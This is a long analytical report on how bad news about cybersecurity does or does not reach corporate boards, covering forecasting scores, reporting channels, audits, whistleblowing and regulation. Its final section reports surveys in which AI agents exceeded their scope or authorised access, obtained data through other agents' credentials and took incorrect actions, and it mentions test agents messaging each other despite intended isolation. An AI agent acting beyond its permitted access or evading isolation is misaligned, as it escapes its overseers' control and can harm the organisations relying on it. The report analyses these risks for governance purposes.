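None of these comparisons proves that changing one control would reduce risk by the same factor, because companies with secure settings probably also have more staff and better backups. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advice, and Coalition sells insurance and security services, so both benefit when companies worry about the weaknesses they measure. A board can still use these results to decide what to test first.

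### Scoring executives' forecasts

A board can also use the Brier score to measure how well its executives understand their own defences. The score is the average of the squared errors described earlier, so lower is better.

Suppose a CISO makes three forecasts before a test. She gives a 90 per cent chance that staff will notice the testers within a day, an 80 per cent chance that the company can restore payroll within a day, and a 30 per cent chance that the testers will reach the customer database. Staff miss the testers, the restore works and the testers reach the database:

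(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

(0.81 + 0.04 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.45

Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25, so her confident forecasts did worse this time than if she had admitted she didn't know. Three forecasts are too few to judge her by, but a pattern would emerge over several tests.

The score also rewards honesty. If the CISO believes there is a 60 per cent chance of noticing the testers and says so, her expected score is 0.24. If she says 90 per cent to reassure the board, her expected score worsens to 0.33.

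People can learn to forecast better. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events. One team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to about an hour of training. They learned, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened. In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the untrained in each of the four years. That would lower a score of 0.25 to about 0.23, a modest gain from about an hour of training.

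No comparable trial seems to exist with security staff who forecast how their own systems will perform. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells calibration training, reports much larger improvements, but mainly on general-knowledge questions. Krisper notes that Hubbard also recommends regular, immediate feedback for evaluating risk-assessment methods. The tournament forecasters were volunteers with no stake in the events. A CISO might learn as quickly as they did and still be reluctant to forecast failure in her own department.

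A single company could adapt the study proposed earlier to its normal testing:

1. Before a test, internal auditors write about ten questions with yes-or-no answers, such as "Will staff report the intrusion within 24 hours?"
2. The chief executive, the CISO and other senior managers each write down a probability for every question without seeing the others' answers.
3. The testers, who have not seen the forecasts, send their results to the auditors and the executives at the same time.
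4. The auditors show each executive their own score, and show the board how often the events that executives called 90 per cent likely really happened.
5. After the repairs, the executives forecast the results of a repeat test.

The executives should know only that the test will happen within the next six months, so that they cannot warn their staff. Ten answers from one test are also not independent. If staff fail to notice the testers on the first day, several other forecasts may be wrong for the same reason, so the board should wait for the results of several tests before it compares executives.

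### When a number becomes a target

The strongest objection to all this is that people improve the number rather than the thing it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A manager whose bonus depends on click rates in phishing tests can send test emails that are easier to spot, and a manager who must close more security flaws can start with the harmless ones. Abhari and colleagues heard that frequent phishing tests encouraged some staff to ignore every external email with a link. That lowers the click rate, but it also means they ignore some emails from customers.

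Outcome measures are harder to manipulate, but a company that knows which systems will be tested can strengthen only those. Executives could also game the Brier score, since they influence the events they forecast. A CISO whose bonus depended on it could forecast a 100% chance that a restore will fail, then neglect the backups. The board should therefore keep the scores out of pay decisions and use them to decide how much weight to give an executive's assurances.

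Paired measures are harder to game. A manager can lower the click rate by using easier emails, but not if the board also sees how difficult the emails were and how many people reported them. It also helps if someone else chooses what to check. If one account in ten lacks the login check, an auditor who tries 30 accounts at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The manager doesn't know which accounts she will choose, so the only way to prepare is to protect more of them.

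## Which reporting channels carry bad news to the top?

In the earlier illustration, a serious finding passed through four layers of management and reached the board intact only 41 per cent of the time. Suppose the company adds a second channel that loses just as many findings but runs through different people. The board misses a finding only if both channels lose it, so the chance that it hears is:

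1 − (0.59 × 0.59) = 65%

A third such channel would raise the chance to 79 per cent. With more channels, directors could also infer more from silence. If they thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a particular serious weakness and heard nothing about it, they should lower that estimate to 37 per cent with one channel and 26 per cent with two.

A second channel adds much less if it shares an unreliable manager with the first. Suppose that both pass through a CISO who reports only half of serious findings, and that the other people in each channel together pass on 82 per cent. Each channel alone still delivers 41 per cent, but together they deliver only:

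0.5 × (1 − 0.18 × 0.18) = 48%

If the CISO passed on four in five warnings, as each of the other layers did in the original example, the two channels together would deliver 61 per cent. A board therefore gains most from a channel that bypasses its least reliable manager. It seldom knows who that is, so it needs several channels that bypass different people.

### The CISO's reporting line

Most CISOs work for the executive whose systems they criticise. IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders, and Artico Search, which recruits them, surveyed more than 600 CISOs. Sixty-four per cent reported to an IT boss, typically the CIO or chief technology officer (Sweeney, *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports*). Only 11 per cent reported to the chief executive (CSO Online, *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines*, 2026).

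A CIO who has promised to deliver a system by June has a reason to play down a security finding that would delay it. When the CISO reports to the CIO, the CIO also sets the CISO's budget and pay. A CISO who reports to the chief executive or the general counsel bypasses the CIO. Reporting to the board bypasses the chief executive too, but directors meet only a few times a year and cannot manage a department. A company can have the CISO report to an executive for daily work and also to a board committee.

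There is little evidence on whether changing whom CISOs report to makes them more candid. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that companies with more security awareness had lower operating income, but this link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. That result is about profit and doesn't show what directors hear.

A 2018 study by Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues found that internal auditors and security teams worked together better where the CISO reported independently of IT. Companies where the two groups worked together well also reported more control weaknesses and detected more security incidents, including some caught before they did serious harm. The extra incidents probably reflect better detection, though companies with more incidents might also have had more reason to bring the two groups together.

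A CISO who is moved out of IT can speak more freely about old software but may take longer to learn that it is in use. Before the American credit bureau Equifax suffered a huge data breach in 2017, its security chief reported to the chief legal officer. A congressional committee later concluded that separating security from IT had left gaps in communication and accountability.

### Private sessions with directors

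In a private session, directors talk to the CISO without the chief executive or other managers in the room. This bypasses the layers above the CISO but not those below. In the four-layer example, even a completely candid CISO could tell the directors about only 64 per cent of serious findings, because the IT manager and the risk team would not have passed on the rest.

If the board meets the CISO without other executives only on request, a CISO who asks for a session looks like she is complaining about her boss. A fixed slot at every board meeting avoids that. Directors can also make candour easier by asking, for example, which risk someone else accepted over her objection, or what she cut from the written report. She still has to work for the executives who left the room, and will probably stop being candid if a director repeats her answer to them.

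A report by IANS, Artico and the CAP Group on how boards work with CISOs concluded that good oversight depends less on how often the CISO reports than on the depth of the discussion and clarity about who decides (AlbanyCEO, *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks*, 2026). That is plausible, but the report surveyed only 17 directors (method note in Content Engine's version of the same article). It also used answers from 663 CISOs to a separate survey about pay and budgets. No study seems to compare what boards with and without private sessions learn.

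### Directors with technical expertise

A private session achieves little if the directors can't follow the answers. In Kroll's 2026 survey, 43 per cent of security decision-makers blamed the disconnect between strategy and security work on gaps in executives' knowledge, and 51 per cent blamed it on differences in risk tolerance, which expertise would not necessarily change.

The most direct evidence on directors comes from *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a study of incidents that American public companies disclosed from 2010 to 2021. The study measured a board's expertise by the proportion of its directors with an IT-related degree. Companies with more such directors had fewer incidents, particularly from phishing, wrongly configured systems and unauthorised access. When incidents happened, attackers compromised fewer records and the financial costs were lower.

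It is hard to tell how much of this the directors caused, because companies often appoint experts after a breach. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach, and half of those then appoint an expert, compared with 5 per cent of the other 900. Of the 95 companies with an expert, 50 have had a breach (53 per cent), compared with 50 of the 905 without one (6 per cent). Someone who compared the two groups without checking the dates would think experts cause breaches.

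The researchers did check the order of events, and found that companies tended to add expertise after an attack and that those that did had fewer breaches later. But a company that has just had an unusually bad year can expect a better one anyway, and it probably replaced software and hired engineers at the same time. Good management may also explain both the expert directors and the good defences.

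The researchers used differences between states in the supply of qualified directors after the states passed laws on disclosing data breaches. A company does not choose how many IT graduates live nearby, so this method helps separate the directors' effect from the company's own quality. It works less well if the laws also changed which incidents companies disclosed.

Expert boards may also disclose breaches differently. In another part of her dissertation, Gao studied how quickly public companies reported data breaches to the SEC. Higher pay for technology executives was associated with faster disclosure, and higher pay for other executives with slower disclosure. Cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the first link and strengthened the second, contrary to the view that such directors speed up reporting. If experienced boards also disclose fewer incidents, some of their apparent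 advantage in *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* could be due to undisclosed incidents.

The results still make it more likely than not that knowledgeable directors help. The researchers found that these directors helped without pushing for more IT spending, though the benefit was larger where IT funding was sufficient. Companies with such directors also wrote more about cybersecurity in their annual reports. The researchers took this as a sign of a better security culture, although a company can write more about security without improving it. A degree is also a rough measure of expertise, since it includes a director who studied computing in 1985 but excludes one who ran a bank's security for ten years without such a degree.

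### Internal audit

Internal auditors normally report to the board's audit committee, which should have a say in who leads them and what that person earns. They bypass the CISO and the CIO and can choose what to check without asking either.

The audit committee may still do nothing about what auditors find. The government alleged that Health Net Federal Services, which ran health benefits for American military families, ignored security warnings from its internal audit department and outside auditors, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*. The company and its parent paid $11.2 million to settle. Health Net denied the allegations, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) notes.

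At Equifax, an internal audit in 2015 found a backlog of more than 8,500 unrepaired software flaws. A US Senate investigation later reported that the company never did a follow-up audit before the 2017 breach, which began with an unrepaired flaw. An audit committee can reduce the risk that serious findings go unfixed by keeping its own list of them and letting only the auditors, not the managers concerned, mark them closed.

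Internal auditors can also miss weaknesses that a skilled tester would find, and they cover only a few systems each year. Because they are employees, they may hesitate to report bad news, as Park noted of information systems auditors.

### Outside testers

An outside tester's report bypasses a manager only if someone else receives it. The consultant who rescored MORSECORP reported the new score to the company, which left its old score on file with the government for another eleven months. LOGZONE's assessors came from the government's own assessment centre (National Law Review, *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026), so the company could not keep their result from the government.

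A board can get some of the same protection by having testers send their full report to the audit committee and the CISO at the same time. Managers can then comment on the findings but not remove them. The committee should also approve the list of systems the testers may attack, because a manager could otherwise keep the weakest system out of the report by excluding it from the test.

Testers may soften their findings if the managers they test also decide whether to rehire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this conflict of interest among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in a field experiment published in 2013. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central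 fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, and a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about computer security. But the experiment is still stronger evidence than any for the other channels, because plants were assigned independent auditors at random and the researchers could compare the reports with actual emissions. A board could copy the method cheaply by choosing the testers itself, paying them from its own budget and having a second firm repeat a few tests.

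A regulator that receives the test results, as in Britain's CBEST scheme, can also demand repairs if the board ignores them. However, managers who expect a regulator to read the report may prepare for the test or argue harder over the wording. Such tests happen too rarely to replace a company's own reporting.

### Confidential near-miss reporting

In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

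The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a scheme for pilots and others to report such events. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details and issues warnings about recurring hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for crimes or accidents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

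The US Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots report problems without going through their employer or the regulator's enforcement staff. It has received more than two million reports, which suggests that many people trust it. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often near misses happen. Many other improvements have also made flying safer since the system began in 1976, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

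A company could set up its own version for security. An employee who typed a password into a fake website, or an engineer who found that a database had been public for a week, would tell a small team outside the normal management chain. The team would pass on the weakness without the person's name, and the company would promise not to punish honest mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, people were more willing to report a fault when they could blame someone else for it, so promising not to blame employees might make them more willing to report faults they caused themselves.

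Bair, Bellovin and colleagues proposed a wider scheme in *That Was Close!* (2018), in which companies would report near misses to an outside body and get some legal protection in return. Such reporting is harder in security than in aviation. Attackers could use a leaked report to exploit a weakness that other companies had not yet repaired, and a report about an unusual system could identify the company even without its name. Employees also cannot report an intrusion that nobody noticed, whereas a pilot usually knows that the aircraft nearly hit something.

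No security scheme seems to have produced results that can be compared with aviation's. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes, but the board studied major incidents rather than near misses, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Whistleblowing

A whistleblower bypasses managers and reports to the board or an outside authority. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf over suspected fraud against it. If the case succeeds, they typically receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 such lawsuits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980, but these covered every kind of fraud.

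In the same year, the government recovered over $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements. The table combines information from the department's fact sheet, its announcements of individual cases, and *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown.

| Organisation | Settlement | How the case began | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill ASC | $14.75 million | No whistleblower mentioned | None reported |
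| Health Net | $11.2 million | Government | None |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Former director | $1,900,000 (19%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Former engineering director | $1,512,000 (18%) |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Whistleblower | $851,000 (19%) |
| Aero Turbine and its owner | $1.75 million | Companies' own disclosure | None |
| Penn State | $1.25 million | Former CIO of a laboratory | $250,000 (20%) |
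| Georgia Tech | $875,000 | Two former security staff | $201,250 (23%) |
| ASRC Federal | $306,722 | Company reported a data breach | None reported |

Five of the nine cases began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, and those five brought in almost half the money. The Department of Justice identifies four of the whistleblowers as former staff, including those in *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* and *Penn State Agrees to Pay $1.25 Million*, but does not describe the MORSECORP whistleblower's job. ASRC Federal promptly told the government about the breach itself, according to the department's *Virginia Contractor Settles False Claims Act Liability*. How to classify the Hill ASC case is less certain, because the department's *Maryland IT Company Agrees to Pay $14.75M* (2025) does not explain how it began.

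In a later case, a former quality-control manager at the machining company Swiss Automation received $65,000, about 15 per cent of the settlement (Qui Notes, *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*). Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 (Department of Justice, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). The spacesuit maker ILC Dover and an affiliate agreed to pay $13 million in November 2026. Whistleblowers started both cases, according to Smoak's *Honeywell Aerospace to Pay Over $2M* (2026) and *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, published by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. ILC did not admit liability, and its parent company said it had resolved the issues before settling (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

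These figures show that insiders can expose security claims the government might otherwise have accepted, but not how often they do. The table omits employees who kept quiet or whose lawsuits failed. Most of the settlements resolved allegations that no court had ruled on, although MORSECORP admitted the facts in its case.

A lawsuit is also a slow way to inform a board. Whistleblowers file these cases under seal, so the company may not learn about one for months. Georgia Tech's former security staff sued in 2022 and the case ended in September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. Attackers would have had plenty of time to exploit a weakness left open for those three years.

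The reward depends on how much money the government recovers, not on how dangerous the weakness is. If Georgia Tech's two whistleblowers split their share equally, each received about $100,000 before tax, after three years. Someone who reports a worse weakness at a company with no government contracts would get nothing under this law. The risks to the whistleblower can be large. Erica Lenore received the $1.9 million that the Department of Justice announced in the Illumina case. She had raised concerns inside the company and was eventually let go, according to News From The States' *Whistleblower who said biotech manufacturer defrauded federal agencies settles lawsuit*.

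Boards can do more to make an internal channel worth using. Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory' in Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends telling staff what has happened to their complaints so that they don't conclude a lawsuit is their only option. EU law already requires most companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, and protects people who use it to report breaches of network security rules, but offers them no reward. California also protects staff at large AI developers who report certain dangers.

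Stubben and Welch (2020) found that American companies with more reports through their internal whistleblowing systems later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Companies that welcome complaints may be better run in other ways, so the complaints did not necessarily prevent the fines. Still, the study suggests that directors may be wrong to take a large number of complaints as a bad sign, and that a board should worry if a company with 10,000 employees receives no internal complaints.

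The American reward system faces a legal challenge. In 2024 a Florida judge ruled that the whistleblower provisions were unconstitutional because the people who sue act as government officers without a proper appointment. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent other constitutional arguments back to the lower court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA*, 2026). Two more appeals courts have similar cases before them (Dinsmore, *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*).

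### What the law requires boards to hear

Some laws specify what must reach a board, while others make directors responsible for security and leave them to arrange their own reports.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Part 500 | Financial companies that the state licenses | A written report from the CISO to the board at least once a year, and prompt news of significant incidents | The last of the 2023 amendments took effect in November 2025 |
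| EU's DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Board responsibility for technology risk, and a report at least once a year on lessons from tests and incidents | In application since January 2025 |
| EU's NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health | Board approval and oversight of security measures, and training for directors | National laws were due by October 2024, but many countries were late |
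| SEC disclosure rules | Companies listed in the United States | Public descriptions of how the board oversees cyber risk and who informs it, and disclosure of serious incidents | Adopted in July 2023 |
| UK Cyber Governance Code of Practice | Medium and large organisations | Formal reports to the board at least quarterly, and regular dialogue with executives such as the CISO | Published in April 2025, voluntary |

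Part 500 is the most specific about bad news. The CISO's report must cover serious cyber risks, how well the security programme works and plans to fix serious inadequacies. The chief executive and the CISO must also sign a yearly statement to the regulator that the company materially complied, or list where it did not. Admitting noncompliance is therefore one of the standard answers, so nobody has to volunteer it. But a CISO who works for the CIO can still write the report, so Part 500 does not guarantee the board a second channel. The largest companies must also have independent audits.

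DORA goes further by requiring several channels. Internal auditors must examine how a company manages technology risk, and regulators can require major companies to run realistic attack tests at least every three years and submit a summary of the findings. A CISO who softened the annual report could be contradicted by the auditors, the testers or the regulator.

NIS2 makes directors liable for some failures but leaves most details of their reports to national law and to companies. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify NIS2. The SEC's rules require listed companies to describe their oversight but not to improve it, and the SEC dropped a proposal to make them disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. The rules also require a company to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Banking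 groups asked the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw that requirement.

General company law does little to ensure that bad news about security reaches directors. After the attack on SolarWinds, shareholders sued its directors, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the disclosure of the attack. A Delaware court dismissed the lawsuit in 2022 because poor reporting did not by itself show that the directors had acted in bad faith. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, can therefore hear very little about security without being liable.

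Researchers do not seem to have studied whether any of these rules makes directors' beliefs about security more accurate. New York's would be a good place to start. A researcher with access to the regulator's files could compare the CISOs' reports with later test results and check whether the reports became more accurate after the 2023 amendments.

### Why people avoid writing things down

Legal risk can make people more or less candid. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a government investigation and concealing a crime after a data breach. His case gives security chiefs a reason to tell the truth. The SolarWinds lawsuit may have had the opposite effect, because the SEC used frank internal messages as evidence and Timothy Brown spent two years defending himself. Engineers who remember the case might report weaknesses by phone to avoid leaving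 a written record.

Companies also try to keep reports out of court through legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who respond to cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who in the company could see the conclusions, so the engineers who needed to fix the weakness might never read how the attackers got in.

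The lawyers had good reason to be careful. In 2020 a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to give an investigator's report to customers suing it over a data breach. Capital One had hired the investigators before the breach and had shared the report widely, which made it look like ordinary business rather than legal advice. Sharing a report so that more people can learn from it may therefore make it harder to withhold from people who sue.

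An oral briefing avoids this risk but leaves directors with no record to compare with the next briefing. It also makes them easier to mislead, and Zatko alleged that Twitter's executives wanted to mislead their board. A company can instead have engineers write down what failed, what they have repaired and what remains unresolved, and have lawyers advise separately on who might be liable. The engineers' report might still reach a court, but a record of prompt repairs can also help the company's defence.

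### Fewer layers and anonymous comparisons

Flostrand and colleagues' first proposal, to have fewer security leaders, would shorten the reporting chain. In the illustration, cutting four layers to two raises the chance that a finding reaches the board to 64 per cent, almost as much as adding a second channel does. However, the remaining managers would each have more findings to handle and might drop more of them. If each passed on only 64 per cent of findings instead of 80, the chance would fall back to 41 per cent.

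They also proposed that companies compare themselves with each other by sharing attack data anonymously. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they suggest storing the data on a blockchain, a shared record that only members could use, but acknowledge that companies are reluctant to reveal attacks. They report no test of either proposal.

Other researchers have shown that anonymous comparison is technically possible. *SCRAM* (2020), by De Castro, Lo and colleagues, describes a pilot with six large companies. Their system used encryption to combine the companies' data without showing any company's figures to the others or to the researchers. It calculated how many companies had adopted each of 171 security controls, and linked the losses from 49 incidents to the controls that had failed. The researchers did not test whether executives rated themselves more accurately after seeing the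 results.

Comparison with peers may not be enough to correct overconfident executives. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who repeatedly competed for bonuses and learned after each round how they ranked against the others. The managers still overestimated how well they would do next time, and they remembered their past results as better than they had been. Security executives might do the same with an anonymous annual comparison. A board could reduce the problem by asking them to write down their expected rank before they see the results, and keeping the answers for the following year.

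## What do leaders get wrong about the AI agents they deploy?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many leaders trust the limits on their AI agents even though their organisations do not enforce those limits. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending emails or changing customer records, often over many steps without anyone approving each one. Companies that build the most advanced AI have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

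### Agents that nobody has listed

Most surveys ask executives about their agents, but Arrakis, a security company, analysed thousands of agents on its customers' systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had credentials for company systems. Some agents run only once a quarter, so two idle months do not prove that a company has forgotten one. A quarterly schedule is a less likely explanation for the 44 per cent that had not run in 180 days.

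Of the agents, 76% were idle, and outsiders could start about a quarter of those because they accepted requests without verifying them. At the same proportions, outsiders could start about 190 idle agents in a company that had 1,000 agents.

These figures do not show what Arrakis's customers believed, and companies that hire a security firm may differ from the rest. But Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that in most companies nobody owns an agent that is no longer used. If so, nobody is responsible for reporting it as a weakness.

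SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53 per cent of surveyed IT and security decision-makers had an automated central inventory of their AI agents, 18 per cent kept a list by hand and 28 per cent had only partial visibility. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey.

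EMA concludes that 47 per cent cannot reliably list their agents, but a company with a dozen agents might keep a reliable list by hand. The 28 per cent who admit they can see only some of their agents are a safer minimum. The true figure could be much higher, because an automated inventory can also miss agents.

In September 2026, EY published a survey of 202 senior AI executives at American public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98 per cent said they had a formal policy on governing AI, but 26 per cent said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. EY sells advice on closing such gaps. The 26 per cent are not overconfident about detection, since they admit they cannot do it. The survey did not test whether the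 others could detect an unauthorised agent.

Security specialists count agents among non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses to log in. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed more than 500 security professionals in 2026. Seventy-six per cent reported growth in these identities, and 74 per cent of organisations already used agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that more than 16 per cent of organisations did not track the creation of AI-related identities. Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing such identities, sponsored that survey.

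*Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) describes a September report warning that non-human identities (NHIs) are outgrowing the systems that track them. The same month, the security company SpyCloud claimed that NHIs had become the most likely way for hackers to get into a company, according to *NHIs Now the Number One Corporate Entry Point for Hackers* (Muncaster, 2026). Even if both warnings are right, they do not show whether executives underestimate the danger.

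### Confidence without the matching control

The EMA survey also asked the same people about their confidence and their practice. TechInformed reports that 94 per cent were very or somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than needed. Only 33 per cent said that new agents received only the access their task required, which leaves 67 per cent who did not. Even if everyone who lacked confidence was in that 67 per cent, the share who were confident without the limit must be at least:

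94 + 67 − 100 = 61%

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) allows similar comparisons. Delinea, which sells access-control software, commissioned a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries who were using or piloting AI.

| Survey | Belief | What respondents also reported | Minimum share who said both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Agents have no excess access (94%) | New agents not limited to the access they need (67%) | 61% |
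| EMA | Agents have no excess access (94%) | An agent had exceeded its scope or authorised access (65%) | 59% |
| EMA | Agents have no excess access (94%) | New agents get broad access, with periodic reviews (38%) | 32% |
| Delinea | Very confident of finding non-human identities (82%) | No real-time checks on how those identities behave (70%) | 52% |
| Delinea | Identity controls are ready for AI (87%) | Governance of identities around AI is deficient (46%) | 33% |

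Some of these people may be right. A company could give a new agent broad access and later remove whatever it does not use, and a company that checks its accounts every night may find them all without real-time monitoring. Confidence is harder to defend among respondents whose agents had already exceeded their scope, because an agent that acts outside its job has usually had access the job did not require. Their organisations may have fixed the problem since. But 36 per cent of all respondents described the event as a near miss, and some may have found it reassuring, as people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

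Other surveys found much less confidence. From May to July 2026, the consultancy PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives ranked attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in preparedness. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that 52 per cent called such attacks the biggest gap. Fewer than a quarter of leaders would let agents contain and fix an attack without human approval.

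Nearly eight in ten executives told Grant Thornton, an audit and advisory firm, that their company could not pass an audit of its AI governance, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026). Only 12 per cent of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey were highly confident that they could prevent attacks through non-human identities.

The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. EMA and Delinea asked people about their own controls, while respondents to the other surveys were asked how those controls would hold up against an attacker or an auditor. People may be more cautious when they imagine someone checking. American defence contractors likewise became less confident in their compliance scores as mandatory outside assessments approached, although that may have had other causes.

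In EY's September survey, 92 per cent of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely says the reviews changed decisions about deployment. A problem could be as small as a missing document, and EY has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells assurance. Still, a company that skips the review has little reason to assume that it would be among the other 8 per cent. In the same survey, 47 per cent admitted bypassing their governance process at some point to meet a deadline.

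A larger survey by EY and the research firm Oxford Economics covered 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 per cent let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6 per cent had what EY calls a full chain of control, meaning they could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all agents. At least 35 per cent therefore do so without the full chain, though some of them may have strong controls on the few agents that matter most.

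In that survey, 99 per cent of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous year that someone had to deal with. EY did not assess severity, so the figure could include trivial errors. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77 per cent of those with the full chain had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62 per cent of the others. Organisations with the full chain were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of the others). That may be sensible, but among those that had seen an incorrect action, 23 per cent had failed to stop at least one from taking effect, despite their controls.

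### Why agents are harder to judge than earlier software

An agent's access often grows one permission at a time. Most agents arrive "one consent screen at a time, with no security review", according to a report by the security company Reco, summarised in Tech News Vision's *Invisible AI Agents Creating New Enterprise Security Risks* (2026). Suppose a sales manager lets an agent read incoming email in January, and a finance manager lets it prepare payments in June. Each decision is reasonable, but a stranger's email can now influence a payment. Ten permissions form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and a manager who approves each permission separately may consider none of the pairs.

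Even a complete list of an agent's permissions can understate what it can do. Pogorelec describes how Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to another agent that had its own credentials. The first agent gets the result without having permission to do the work. For example, an auditor who checked only the first agent's access would correctly conclude that it could not open payroll records, but would miss that it could get the information through the second agent.

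Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. In the EMA survey, 32 per cent said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 per cent said they could detect it within hours but needed manual steps to contain it. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 30 actions in five minutes and 1,440 in four hours. If a reviewer needs one minute for each action, she can review only a sixth of them. She must slow the agent down, check only a sample or stop reading carefully.

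Many companies have chosen not to review every action their AI systems take. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, but does not name a sponsor. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half of respondents said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Some of these systems are ordinary automation rather than agents. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25 per cent reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

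In EY's September survey, nearly three-quarters of companies required a person's involvement in important decisions, according to Geller (2026), in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*. Yet 85 per cent of those that used agents said that some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. Both can be true, because the requirement covers only the decisions that someone has classed as important. Directors who hear only about the requirement may be reassured, but they do not learn which decisions it leaves out, or how much harm agents could do through many small actions it doesn't cover.

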